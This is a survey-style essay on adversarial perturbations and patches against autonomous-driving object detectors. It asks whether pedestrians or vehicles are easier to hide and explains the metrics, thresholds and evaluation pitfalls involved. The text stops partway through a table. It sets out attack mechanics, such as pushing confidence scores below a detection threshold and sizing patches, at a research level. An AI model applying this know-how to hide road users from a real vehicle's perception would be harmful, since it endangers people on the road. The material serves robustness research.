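# Adversarial perturbations against object detectors in autonomous driving: why robustness differs between pedestrians and vehicles

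## How a driving system detects road users and what a perturbation changes

An object detector is a neural network that takes one image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (pedestrian, car, cyclist) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars run such detectors on their camera images to find the people and vehicles around them. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image designed to make the detector err. Even a change too faint for a person to notice can make the detector miss a road user or draw the box in the wrong place.

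It is not clear whether pedestrians or vehicles are more vulnerable to perturbations. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reported that in a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, perturbing 14 consecutive camera frames was enough to cause accidents with pedestrians, compared with 48 for vehicles. Some tests of detectors alone rank people as the more robust class. These results need not conflict, because the number of frames needed to cause a crash depends on everything the car does after detection as well as on the detector itself.

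### From the image to the brakes

Driving software usually has three parts. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, describes them as perception, which identifies what is around the car; planning, which chooses a path; and control, which issues steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each part relies on the output of the one before it, so a perception error can lead to a wrong braking command.

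Perception begins with the detector, which produces a large set of candidates. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) write each candidate as a triple (b, c, p), where b gives the position, width and height of the box, c is a confidence between 0 and 1, and p lists a probability for each class. Several candidates may cover the same car and others may cover no object, so two filters remove some of them.

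One filter is a confidence threshold, which discards detections that score below it. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, lists thresholds of 0.2 for one of its camera detectors and 0.35 for its standard detector on LiDAR data (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses). An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian only has to lower the score below the threshold, for example from 0.36 to 0.34 when the threshold is 0.35.

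The other filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. Within each class, it discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box it has kept. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Most detectors use this filter, though some newer designs do without it.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame. In the design Jha and colleagues describe, each object has its own Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the object's next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The tracker uses IoU to match the predicted boxes with the newly detected ones. The result is a track, a running record of one object's position and velocity. The effect of a single missed detection depends on how readily the tracker starts and drops tracks.

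Sensor fusion then combines the evidence from camera, LiDAR and radar, and systems differ by design in how much they rely on the camera. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data before detection. Late fusion merges finished detections, for instance by projecting a LiDAR box into the camera image and matching it to a camera box if their IoU is high enough. The Apollo pipeline, as Jha and colleagues describe it, tracks objects in the camera image before fusion, whereas Autoware's tracker takes in detections from up to 12 separate channels and does much of the combining itself. In Autoware's default configuration, the detectors of road users use only LiDAR and the camera detector for pedestrians and cyclists is optional, so a perturbed camera image would not change the list of road users.

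A prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will go. The planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions, and the controller turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. Apollo smooths these commands to avoid sudden changes.

Some cars instead use end-to-end systems, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*). Such a system need not produce a list of boxes for anyone to attack or check, and it is unclear how far findings about perturbed detections apply to it. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), excludes end-to-end driving.

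### What counts as a perturbation

Let x be the clean image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 255, and let δ be the change. The detector receives x′ = x + δ. The most common limit on δ caps the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Zhang and Wang (2019) set ε to 8 in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, so a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The maximum change is about 3% of the full range.

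Within this limit the attacker looks for the δ that does the most damage, and a loss function supplies the measure of damage. A detector's training loss is a number that grows as its output departs from the truth. It has one part for wrong classes and one for misplaced boxes, and often a further part for whether a box contains any object at all. Training lowers this number by adjusting the network. An attack leaves the network alone and raises the number by adjusting the image:

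choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the detector, y the true list of objects and L the loss. Raising the training loss causes errors without controlling which kind. An attacker who wants a specific error picks a different loss, such as the confidence of the boxes around real pedestrians, and lowers it. The choice between raising and lowering is partly notational. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write attacks generally as a minimisation, while Wu and colleagues use one loss in both directions. Raising it fills the frame with false boxes, and lowering it suppresses the real ones.

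Zhang and Wang found that attacking only the classification part of the loss also made the boxes less accurate, and that attacking only the box part also made classification worse. They attribute both effects to the shared layers at the base of the network, which serve both tasks, and to duplicate removal, which uses scores and positions together.

Perturbations also differ in how widely they apply. An image-specific perturbation fits one frame, so the attacker has to compute a new δ for each frame, which adds considerable work over a run of 14 or 48 frames. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker can add to any image. Wu and colleagues tested both in simulated drives and found that universal perturbations were generally less effective but still reduced tracking accuracy substantially.

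A patch confines the change to a small region, usually a rectangle. Attackers typically don't try to hide the patch from people, and its size and position constrain them more than any cap on pixel values. A detector's robustness to whole-image perturbations at ε = 8 is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to patches, and vice versa.

### Hiding, moving, mislabelling and inventing

A perturbed detector can make four errors that matter to a driver. It can miss a real object, report it in the wrong place, give it the wrong class, or report an object that does not exist. An attack meant to cause the first error is called a hiding attack. Nguyen and colleagues call the first error vanishing, the third miscategorisation and the fourth fabrication. They treat attacks on the position and size of bounding boxes as attacks on a particular component of the detector.

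If the detector misses a pedestrian and no later part of the system compensates, the car will not brake for them. If it detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car may stop unnecessarily. Shifting an object's detected position can cause either failure. Jha and colleagues shifted the apparent path of a road user out of the car's lane, so that the car kept its speed, or into the lane, so that it braked hard. They also made objects disappear. A large enough shift probably also stops the system from matching a box to its existing track, because the box no longer overlaps its predicted position.

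Mislabelling an object matters because later stages use the class. Autoware's tracker, for example, keeps separate track types for vehicles and pedestrians, so a mislabelled object can be given the wrong type. The class also matters when a perturbation creates false objects. Wu and colleagues tested universal perturbations that made one detector output mostly false birds and another mostly false chairs. They point out that a driving system that mainly tracks vehicles would often filter out such boxes, which makes the attack weaker than the raw count of errors suggests.

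### Who can change the image

In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) divided the attacks in 53 papers on AI security in autonomous driving into physical-layer attacks, which work from outside the car, and cyber-layer attacks, which need access to its internal systems. Of the attacks they counted, 63.0% changed the scene, such as an object's surface, and 27.8% interfered with a sensor, for example by shining light into it. Only six, or 11.1%, were cyber-layer attacks.

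Jha and colleagues, whose attack is one of the six, assume an attacker who knows the driving software's source code and can read and alter the live camera stream but cannot tamper with the brake and steering commands. This attacker can compute a new perturbation for each frame, place it anywhere in the picture, and start or stop the attack at a chosen moment.

An attacker who can only alter objects in the scene has none of this freedom, but does not need to break into the car. A pattern on a jacket or a car door has to survive printing and keep working as the distance, viewing angle and light change. I would not expect a frame count from one setting to hold in the other. Fooling the detector for 14 frames is a short run for someone who rewrites every image, but it may be hard to do with a fixed pattern that the camera passes at speed.

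The attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey were white-box, so many of the published success rates apply to attackers with full knowledge of the model.

### How researchers measure the damage

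A benchmark decides whether a predicted box counts as a detection by measuring its IoU with the true box. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The KITTI driving benchmark requires an overlap of 50% for pedestrians and cyclists (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, 2012), so this box counts as a detection. It requires 70% for cars, so a car with the same IoU would count as missed. Raw KITTI scores for cars and pedestrians are therefore not directly comparable.

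Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Take an invented example with four pedestrians in one image, where the detector draws five boxes and no box at all for the fourth pedestrian:

| Box | On a real pedestrian? | Score, clean image | Score, perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.80 |
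| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| C | no | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| E | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps boxes A to D on the clean image. Three of these boxes are correct, and they cover three of the four pedestrians, so precision and recall are both 0.75. On the perturbed image it keeps only A and C, one of which is correct, so precision drops to 0.5 and recall to 0.25.

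Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. For a small example like this one, we can calculate it by going through the boxes from highest to lowest score, adding up the precision at each correct box, and dividing by the number of real objects. This gives (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.69 for the clean image and (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.60 for the perturbed one. Recall at the fixed threshold falls by two thirds, so a car using that threshold would miss two more pedestrians. AP falls by only about an eighth because it depends on the order of the scores, not their level.

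Both *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) and *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) define AP separately for each class and call the mean over classes mAP. Nguyen and colleagues use AP to mean an average over all classes, which can't be used to compare pedestrians with vehicles.

Attack success rate is the share of frames or objects on which an attack achieves its aim, and it is the least standardised of these measures. In the example, the perturbation hid two of the three pedestrians the detector had found before, a success rate of 67%. Counting every pedestrian without a box, including the one the detector had already missed, gives 75%. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that counts an image as a success only if every box in it disappears, which would make the rate zero. Success rates from different papers may therefore be barely comparable.

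None of these measures covers how long an error lasts or how the car behaves. Persistence addresses duration by counting the consecutive frames for which a detection or its absence lasts. Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure, grading attacks by whether the error appears in a single frame, unreliably across several frames, or in every frame. An attack that works on fewer than 90% of frames gets the middle grade at best.

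A system-level effect is a change in what the vehicle does, such as a collision or an unneeded stop. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the works in their survey tested for such effects, but only 7.4% of the works on camera object detection did. They then tested attacks on stop-sign detection in a simulated car under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that the results for the detector and for the car often contradicted each other. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks that hide physical objects produced any system-level effect in closed-loop driving, where the car's own movements change what the camera records next.

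## What detector tests show about pedestrians and vehicles

Few studies of attacks on detectors report separate results for people and vehicles. Those that test ordinary image detectors mostly find that people are harder to hide than vehicles. The most detailed per-class results from driving data come from detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, and under attack these perform worse on pedestrians than on cars. The studies also use different images, attacks and scoring rules, and some of these differences alone could make one class appear more robust than the other.

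### Universal perturbations on everyday photographs

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ranked five classes from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs: person, car, truck, traffic light and stop sign. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes image regions and then classifies them. For each class, they computed one universal perturbation, aimed only at boxes of that class, and added it to every image. They capped the change to any pixel value at 10 and counted an object as found if the detector's confidence was above 0.7.

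Teli and Oh then strengthened the attack in two ways, by allowing larger pixel changes and by running more rounds of optimisation, and scored each with two measures. Person came first in all four resulting rankings. Car came second in three, and stop sign came second in the fourth but last in two others. With larger pixel changes, the order was person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign under both measures. Teli and Oh consider this the more important test because the size of the pixel changes determines how visible the perturbation is.

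The first measure is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object of the class. A street scene with ten people therefore counts as a success even if the detector misses nine of them. This makes classes that tend to appear in groups look more robust. Suppose a perturbation hides each object with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The detector would then succeed on half of the images with a single car, but on 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, of the images with four people, even though each person is as easy to hide as the car.

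The second measure, the average number of objects the detector finds per image, has a similar weakness because it doesn't divide by the number present. If images of people contain four people on average and images of cars contain two cars, an attack that hides half the people and half the cars leaves the detector finding two people and one car per image. People again score higher, even though there is no difference in robustness.

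Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the opposite rule in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, which tests patches on pedestrians. They count an attack on an image as successful if any one person goes undetected, because one unseen pedestrian is enough for a collision. In the example with four people, their rule would give the attack a success rate of 94%, while the first measure used by Teli and Oh would give the detector a survival rate of 94%. For a car approaching a crossing, Cao and colleagues' rule is closer to what matters.

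The choice of images also limits the result. Teli and Oh deliberately used COCO's training set, on which the detector had been trained, because they wanted pictures in which it worked before the attack. They also dropped any picture in which it found no object of the target class, which makes sense because an attack can't hide an object the detector already misses. But detectors tend to be more confident on their training images than on new ones, so the attack has to reduce their confidence by more. This advantage may well differ between classes, and the test can't show which class it helps.

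Person also had far more training images than any other class, 64,115 against 12,251 for car, so its lead could reflect the training data as much as how people look. But the number of images doesn't explain the rest of the order, because traffic lights ranked above trucks every time despite having fewer training images (4,139 against 6,127).

In the study, it was harder to make this detector miss every person in a familiar photograph than to make it miss every car. This does not establish that an individual pedestrian is harder to hide than an individual car.

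### Painted cars and patterned clothing in a simulator

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 48 detectors against 23 published physical attacks, which range from printed patches to full coats of patterned paint. They copied the published patterns onto cars, people and traffic signs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and photographed each object in ten weather conditions, at five distances and from sixteen directions. They used identical settings for every attack, which is rarely possible in outdoor experiments because shadows and camera angles shift between runs.

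The attacks reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for pedestrians. These losses are relative, so a detector that found 80% of the cars in clean images would find 40% after losing half of its recall.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the attacks. The stronger vehicle attacks take the object's three-dimensional shape into account, so the pattern keeps working as the camera moves around the car. Most attacks on people use flat patches that work only under specific conditions. For instance, a patch on someone's chest is barely visible from the side. The results within each class fit this explanation. The most effective attack on people, AdvTexture, makes some allowance for three-dimensional space. Some vehicle attacks had success rates above 70%, while others stayed below 20%, no better than most of the attacks on people.

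If the explanation is right, the benchmark mainly compares two collections of attacks, and the ranking could change once someone designs better patterns for clothing. A direct test would optimise full-surface patterns and flat patches in the same way for a person and a car. The results also depend on the detector. Most of the vehicle attacks were less effective against newer designs such as the YOLO series, a family of fast detectors common in driving research, so the 50% figure probably overstates the danger to a car using one of these detectors.

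A much smaller experiment in the same simulator also found vehicles easier to hide, at least in still images. In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Li, Dai and Xiong (2024) applied two published patterns to a pedestrian and two to a car, then tested the smallest versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on the resulting images. YOLOv8 detected the patterned pedestrian with an average confidence of about 0.92 over four images, which included front and back views. Its average for the car was 0.36 over six images, and it missed the car in both views from behind. The older YOLOv5 missed the car in all six images and the pedestrian in two of four.

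These differences are large, but they come from ten images, and the patterns were different for each class. One of the two vehicle patterns came from work on general image classification, and as far as Li and colleagues knew, nobody had tried it on vehicles before. They give no confidence scores for the same still images without the patterns, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the classes the attacks caused.

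The order changed when they filmed an approach at 30 mph from 50 metres away. At about 36 metres, roughly the distance a human driver needs to react and stop, YOLOv8 detected the vehicle but not the pedestrian. Closer in, both detectors found all the patterned objects. Li and colleagues think the outline of a distant pedestrian may be hard to make out. If so, the miss at 36 metres has more to do with distance than with the pattern.

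### Results on driving data

The class-by-class results closest to real driving come from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with six cameras and a LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) tested six detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data to place objects in three dimensions, and one that uses only cameras. The attack changed only the camera images, adding a simulated patch on the road near a stationary car. The patch was meant to lower the detector's confidence in every object in the scene.

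This design avoids the main problem with PADetBench. A single patch lies on the road, unattached to any road user, and acts on all classes at once, so no class needed its own pattern. The patch badly affected two of the six fusion detectors. Both are called BEVFusion but come from different research groups, and both merge camera and LiDAR data into a single top-down map of the scene. The table gives the AP of each class without and with the patch, and the loss as a share of the clean value.

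| Class | BEVFusion-PKU, AP | Loss | BEVFusion-MIT, AP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.990 → 0.242 | 75.6% | 0.989 → 0.337 | 65.9% |
| Car | 0.453 → 0.136 | 70.0% | 0.538 → 0.279 | 48.1% |
| Truck | 0.448 → 0.116 | 74.1% | 0.939 → 0.652 | 30.6% |
| Bus | 1.000 → 0.524 | 47.6% | 0.858 → 0.720 | 16.1% |
| Trailer | 0.991 → 0.239 | 75.9% | 0.992 → 0.488 | 50.8% |
| Bicycle | 0.989 → 0.604 | 38.9% | 0.990 → 0.772 | 22.0% |

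Detection accuracy fell more for pedestrians than for cars on both detectors, though the gap was wide on one and narrow on the other. The drop also varied widely among vehicle classes. On BEVFusion-PKU, accuracy fell about as much for trailers as for pedestrians, but far less for buses. Whether vehicles appear more or less robust than pedestrians therefore depends on which vehicles a study includes, and many studies include only cars.

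The gap between pedestrians and cars is only limited evidence of a difference in robustness. The test used 375 frames from selected scenes, and scores without the patch were almost perfect for pedestrians but only about 0.5 for cars. The patch also mainly disrupted the detection of objects near it. If the pedestrians in these scenes were closer to the patch than the cars were, their score would have fallen more for that reason alone.

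The road patch changed the other four fusion detectors' AP for cars and pedestrians by less than 1%. The camera-only detector, BEVFormer, lost about 7% of its AP for pedestrians and gained slightly for cars. So the large losses for pedestrians occurred in only two designs, but they do show that the person class is not robust in general, as someone might conclude from Teli and Oh's ranking.

Other work on camera-based 3D detectors shows how fragile they are but reveals little about differences between classes. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) reports that BEVFormer's mean AP over all classes fell from 37.0 to 6.3 out of 100 when an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1. With an average this low, AP must have fallen for most classes, but the average doesn't show whether it fell more for pedestrians or cars.

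Some studies report results for only one class. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives results for a perturbed version of KITTI, but only for cars, the most common class in the data. In one fusion detector, perturbing the camera image lowered the AP for easily visible cars from 91.6 to 87.8. Cao and colleagues report results only for pedestrians. When they tested their patches on detectors they hadn't used to design them, the best patches hid at least one person in up to 52% of images. Comparing these two results wouldn't show which class is more robust, because the detectors, attacks, sensors and scoring rules all differ. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem across the field in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, and consider it nearly impossible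 to compare attacks and defences thoroughly without standardised evaluation.

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to shift LiDAR measurements by amounts within the sensor's normal error, about 1 to 3 centimetres at typical urban distances. On KITTI, this reduced detection accuracy by 0.2% for cars, 13% for pedestrians and 14% for cyclists. On nuScenes, with a different detector, accuracy for pedestrians fell by 32%. These tests didn't measure the effect of perturbing camera images, but they suggest that the class a detector is weak on can change with the sensor.

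### How the ranking can flip on the same data

Even a single set of results can support both rankings. Take an invented detector that finds 60% of pedestrians and 90% of vehicles on clean images, and 45% and 70% on perturbed ones:

| | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, clean images | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall, perturbed images | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Loss in percentage points | 15 | 20 |
| Loss as a share of clean recall | 25% | 22% |
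| Missed per 100, clean → perturbed | 40 → 55 | 10 → 30 |

Vehicles lose more in percentage points, but pedestrians lose a larger share of what the detector found before the attack. Which class appears more vulnerable therefore depends on whether a study reports absolute or relative losses.

Both calculations are correct. The relative loss measures the share of the detector's original performance that the attack removes. It is useful for comparing attacks, and Lian and colleagues use it. The absolute loss is the number of additional road users the detector misses out of every 100, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know. Neither measures the total number missed. In the example, the detector misses 55 pedestrians and 30 vehicles under attack, but it had already missed 40 of those pedestrians before the attack.

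In real results, too, the class that looks more vulnerable can depend on whether the loss is measured as a percentage of clean AP or in points. On BEVFusion-MIT, cars lost a larger share of their clean AP than trucks (48% against 31%) but fewer points (26 against 29). Pedestrians did worse than cars by both measures on BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU. They lost 65 points against 26 for cars on the first detector, and 75 against 32 on the second.

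Absolute losses are particularly misleading for a class that the detector handles badly even without an attack. If it finds only one pedestrian in ten, no attack can reduce its recall by more than 10 percentage points. Publishing the clean and perturbed values for each class avoids this problem because readers can then calculate either the absolute or the relative loss.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

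Reporting both losses doesn't remove the effect of unequal clean accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker has to lower the confidence score by just over 0.05 to hide a pedestrian who scores 0.55, but by just over 0.45 to hide a car that scores 0.95. If the pedestrian disappears first, this may only show that the detector's confidence was already low. A fairer test would compare pedestrians and cars that had similar scores on the clean image. Teli and Oh dropped images in which the detector found nothing, which partly helps, but they didn't match scores between classes.

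Researchers can reasonably compare pedestrians and cars either at the same distance or at the same size in the image, and they should state which they are doing. Comparing a pedestrian and a car that are both 30 metres away shows which one the driving system is more likely to miss at that range, including the effect of the car filling more of the image. Comparing a nearby pedestrian with a distant car of the same size in the image removes that effect and shows whether anything else about people or cars makes them easier to hide.

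Image resolution also affects how well patches work. Cao and colleagues found that patches designed on images about 600 pixels across performed poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where pedestrians fill a smaller part of the picture.

The same limit on how much each pixel can change can also allow a larger total change to one object than to another. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a car's is 120 wide and 100 high. If each pixel value can change by at most 8, an attacker can alter 4,000 pixels inside the pedestrian's box and 12,000 inside the car's, so the total change available on the car is three times as large.

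With patches, the difference is reversed. A patch 40 pixels square covers 40% of that pedestrian's box but only 13% of the car's. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, argue that a fixed patch size is unfair for this reason, and they scale each patch to the size of its target. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* takes the same approach and reports that BEVFormer's mean AP fell from 12.7 with patches covering 1% of each object's box to 2.1 with patches covering 10%. A test that used one patch size for every object could therefore easily create a gap between classes.

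A patch also hides part of the object, whatever is printed on it, so Xie and colleagues compared their universal patch with a random pattern of the same size. On KITTI, one detector scored 64.4 on easily visible objects without a patch, 53.6 with the random pattern and 44.2 with the adversarial patch. More than half of the loss from the adversarial patch came from covering the object. Without this control, researchers comparing classes could mistake ordinary occlusion for adversarial weakness, especially for pedestrians, who have less surface area.

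Attack effort is harder to equalise. More rounds of optimisation usually make an attack stronger at the same cap. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a one-step attack reduced the DETR3D detector's mean AP to 0.14, and a stronger ten-step attack reduced it to 0.05. If cars take more steps to hide than pedestrians, a short attack will make cars look more robust, and a longer one may remove the difference.

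Giving every image the same number of steps doesn't fully solve this. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, attacked images of people from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and found that some needed far more steps than others. They improved their success rate by up to 5.78% by giving more steps to the images they expected to be difficult, while using fewer steps on average. They tested only people, but the same problem affects comparisons between classes. Researchers should run the attack on both classes until its success rate levels off, and also publish the results at several numbers of steps before that point.

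Comparing pedestrians with vehicles also requires attacks that have the same goal for both. Xie and colleagues trained one of their universal patches to make the detector label cars as pedestrians and objects of every other class as cars. This is adequate for testing whether a patch transfers between detectors, but separate scores for cars and pedestrians would compare two different tasks, since making a detector mistake a car for a pedestrian may be harder or easier than the reverse.

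Finally, the rule for counting a detection has to treat the classes alike. KITTI requires more overlap for cars, so a car's box fails after a sideways shift of about 18% of its width, while a pedestrian's box can move by 33%. An attack that shifts boxes of equal size would therefore appear to affect cars more. In the earlier example, however, the pedestrian's box is so much narrower that it fails after 13 pixels, compared with 21 for the car's.

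Cao and colleagues object to using any overlap threshold because they found that a patch could break one box into several smaller ones, none of which overlapped the pedestrian enough to count. Average precision dropped almost to zero even though the detector still reported someone there, and a car would probably have slowed down. They count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person. This avoids exaggerating the danger, but it can understate the danger in a crowd, where the box around one person may overlap a neighbour whom the detector has missed.

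## Why pedestrians and vehicles can fail differently in a single image

People and vehicles differ in size, shape, movement and surroundings, and any of these differences could make one class easier to hide from a detector. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but usually on people alone or on images without an attack. Most explanations of a gap between the classes are therefore partly measured and partly inferred.

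### Distance from the threshold

To hide an object, an attacker has to push its confidence score s below the threshold τ. The gap between them, s − τ, is called the margin, and the size of the pixel change needed to close it depends on how strongly the score responds to the pixels. The gradient ∇s lists how much the score changes when each pixel value rises by one. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by changing every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. To first order, the score then falls by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, known as its L1 norm. The smallest cap that hides the object is therefore

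ε_min ≈ (s − τ) / ‖∇s‖₁

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general form of this rule for the loss of an image classifier and reports experiments that closely match it. The paper also explains that random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the score largely cancel out, while those of an adversarial perturbation all push the score in the same direction.

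In the earlier comparison, the pedestrian scores 0.55 and the car 0.95, with a threshold of 0.5. If the gradient norm is 0.05 for both, the pedestrian disappears at an ε of 1 and the car at an ε of 9, so an attack capped at 8 can hide only the pedestrian. But if the car's gradient norm were nine times as large, both would disappear at 1. A lower score therefore makes an object easier to hide only if the other object's gradient norm isn't large enough to offset the difference.

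A larger gradient could partly offset the advantage of large objects. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in common untrained networks, the gradient's L1 norm grows with the square root of the number of input values. The growth persisted after training, although stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a network's response smooth) weakened it. They studied whole images, not boxes within an image. If the same rule held inside a box, a car covering three times as many pixels as a pedestrian would have a gradient norm about 1.7 times as large. In the example, the car would then disappear at an ε of about 5 instead of 9, still well above the pedestrian's 1.

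Xu and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts how hard people are to hide. For each person, they divided the margin, on a logarithmic scale, by the size of the gradient, corrected for the curvature of the score, and compared the result with the number of steps an attack needed. On BDD100K, these two measures ranked the images in almost the same order for one attack (a rank correlation of 0.975, where 1 means the same order) and agreed moderately for another (0.607). The first attack moves the image in small steps along the gradient, so the number of steps should roughly follow the distance to the threshold, which makes the high correlation less surprising. The second attack has a somewhat different objective, so its lower correlation is better evidence that the margin matters in general.

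Even without an attack, a detector may give many pedestrians confidence scores only a little above the detection threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors, without any attack, on street images containing about 195,000 pedestrians. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the small version of YOLOv12 missed 62% of pedestrians instead of 31%, so nearly a third of the pedestrians had scores between those two thresholds. For Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, that share was under 3%.

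Neither study included vehicles. The margin helps to explain why some people are easier to hide than others, but it is still only a proposed explanation for the gap between people and vehicles. The formula predicts that whichever class the detector scores higher relative to the gradient will be more robust, and that class can differ between detectors.

### Size in the image

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of object size directly, though not separately for pedestrians and cars. They computed perturbations on a few detectors, changing each pixel value by at most 10, and tested them on a wide range of others. They classed objects covering fewer than 32 × 32 pixels as small and those covering more than 96 × 96 as large. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the perturbations reduced accuracy by 27% for small objects and 14% for large ones.

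Nguyen and colleagues report that older detectors lost 10 to 20 percentage points more on small objects than on large ones, and that the difference was smaller for newer detectors. However, the ratio between the two losses can be larger in newer designs. One version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector that finds objects from a text description, lost 12% on small objects and 1.5% on large ones. One version of YOLOv3 was an exception among the older detectors, losing slightly less on small objects (21%) than on large ones (22%).

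In a simple camera model, an object's size in pixels is its real size multiplied by the focal length and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall counts as small beyond about 29 metres, while a car seen from behind, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, counts as small only beyond about 51 metres. Between those distances, the size effect should disadvantage the pedestrian.

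Some of the difference in robustness between small and large objects occurs without an attack. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) degraded images with pixelation, blur and simulated air turbulence, and found that detectors kept more of their accuracy on large objects. Across the classes in COCO, robustness to pixelation correlated with average object size at 0.52. Nguyen and colleagues also tested random noise but didn't break those results down by size, so it is unclear how much of the extra loss on small objects required an adversarial perturbation.

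A similar bias appears in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, attacked networks that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. In two of these networks, the attacks often erased small objects while large ones survived. The usual score pools the pixels of each class over all images, so large objects dominate it. One network's pooled score fell from 72% to 33% under attack. When Halmosi and colleagues scored each image separately and averaged the results, the score fell from 74% to 13%. If pedestrians are the smaller objects in a dataset, a pooled score could similarly hide how badly attacks affect them.

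However, pedestrians in street images are not always easier to hide. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, optimised a patch for each of eleven models, using photographs that each contained one person. They added the patch digitally and scaled it to the person. To exclude failures caused by covering part of the body, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch.

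They then applied the same patches to pedestrians from the Waymo driving dataset, who were harder for every model to detect even without a patch. The patches' success rate rose from 78% to 86% against YOLO11s and from 62% to 80% against RT-DETRv2, but fell from 65% to 39% against YOLO26s. Liang and colleagues hadn't optimised the patches on street images, which may explain why some worked less well there. People who are harder to detect therefore aren't necessarily easier to hide, though this result doesn't refute the size effect.

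A patch of fixed size may completely cover a small object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports that, with KITTI images scaled to 224 × 740 pixels, 44.6% of the objects are smaller than a 32 × 32 pixel patch and 75.9% are smaller than a 64 × 64 pixel patch.

### Narrow boxes

Pedestrians are also narrow, which makes their boxes sensitive to sideways errors. Suppose a box is w pixels wide and h high, and an attack moves it sideways by d pixels without changing its size. The old and new boxes share an area of (w − d)h and together cover (w + d)h. The height cancels out:

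IoU = (w − d) / (w + d), which gives d = w (1 − IoU) / (1 + IoU)

The box can move by a quarter of its width (d = w/4) before the IoU falls below 0.6. The table applies this to three road users 30 metres away, again with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The dimensions are rough assumptions.

| Road user | Real size (width × height) | Size in the image | Largest shift for an IoU of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
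| Child | 0.35 × 1.1 m | 12 × 37 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Adult | 0.5 × 1.7 m | 17 × 57 pixels | 4 pixels |
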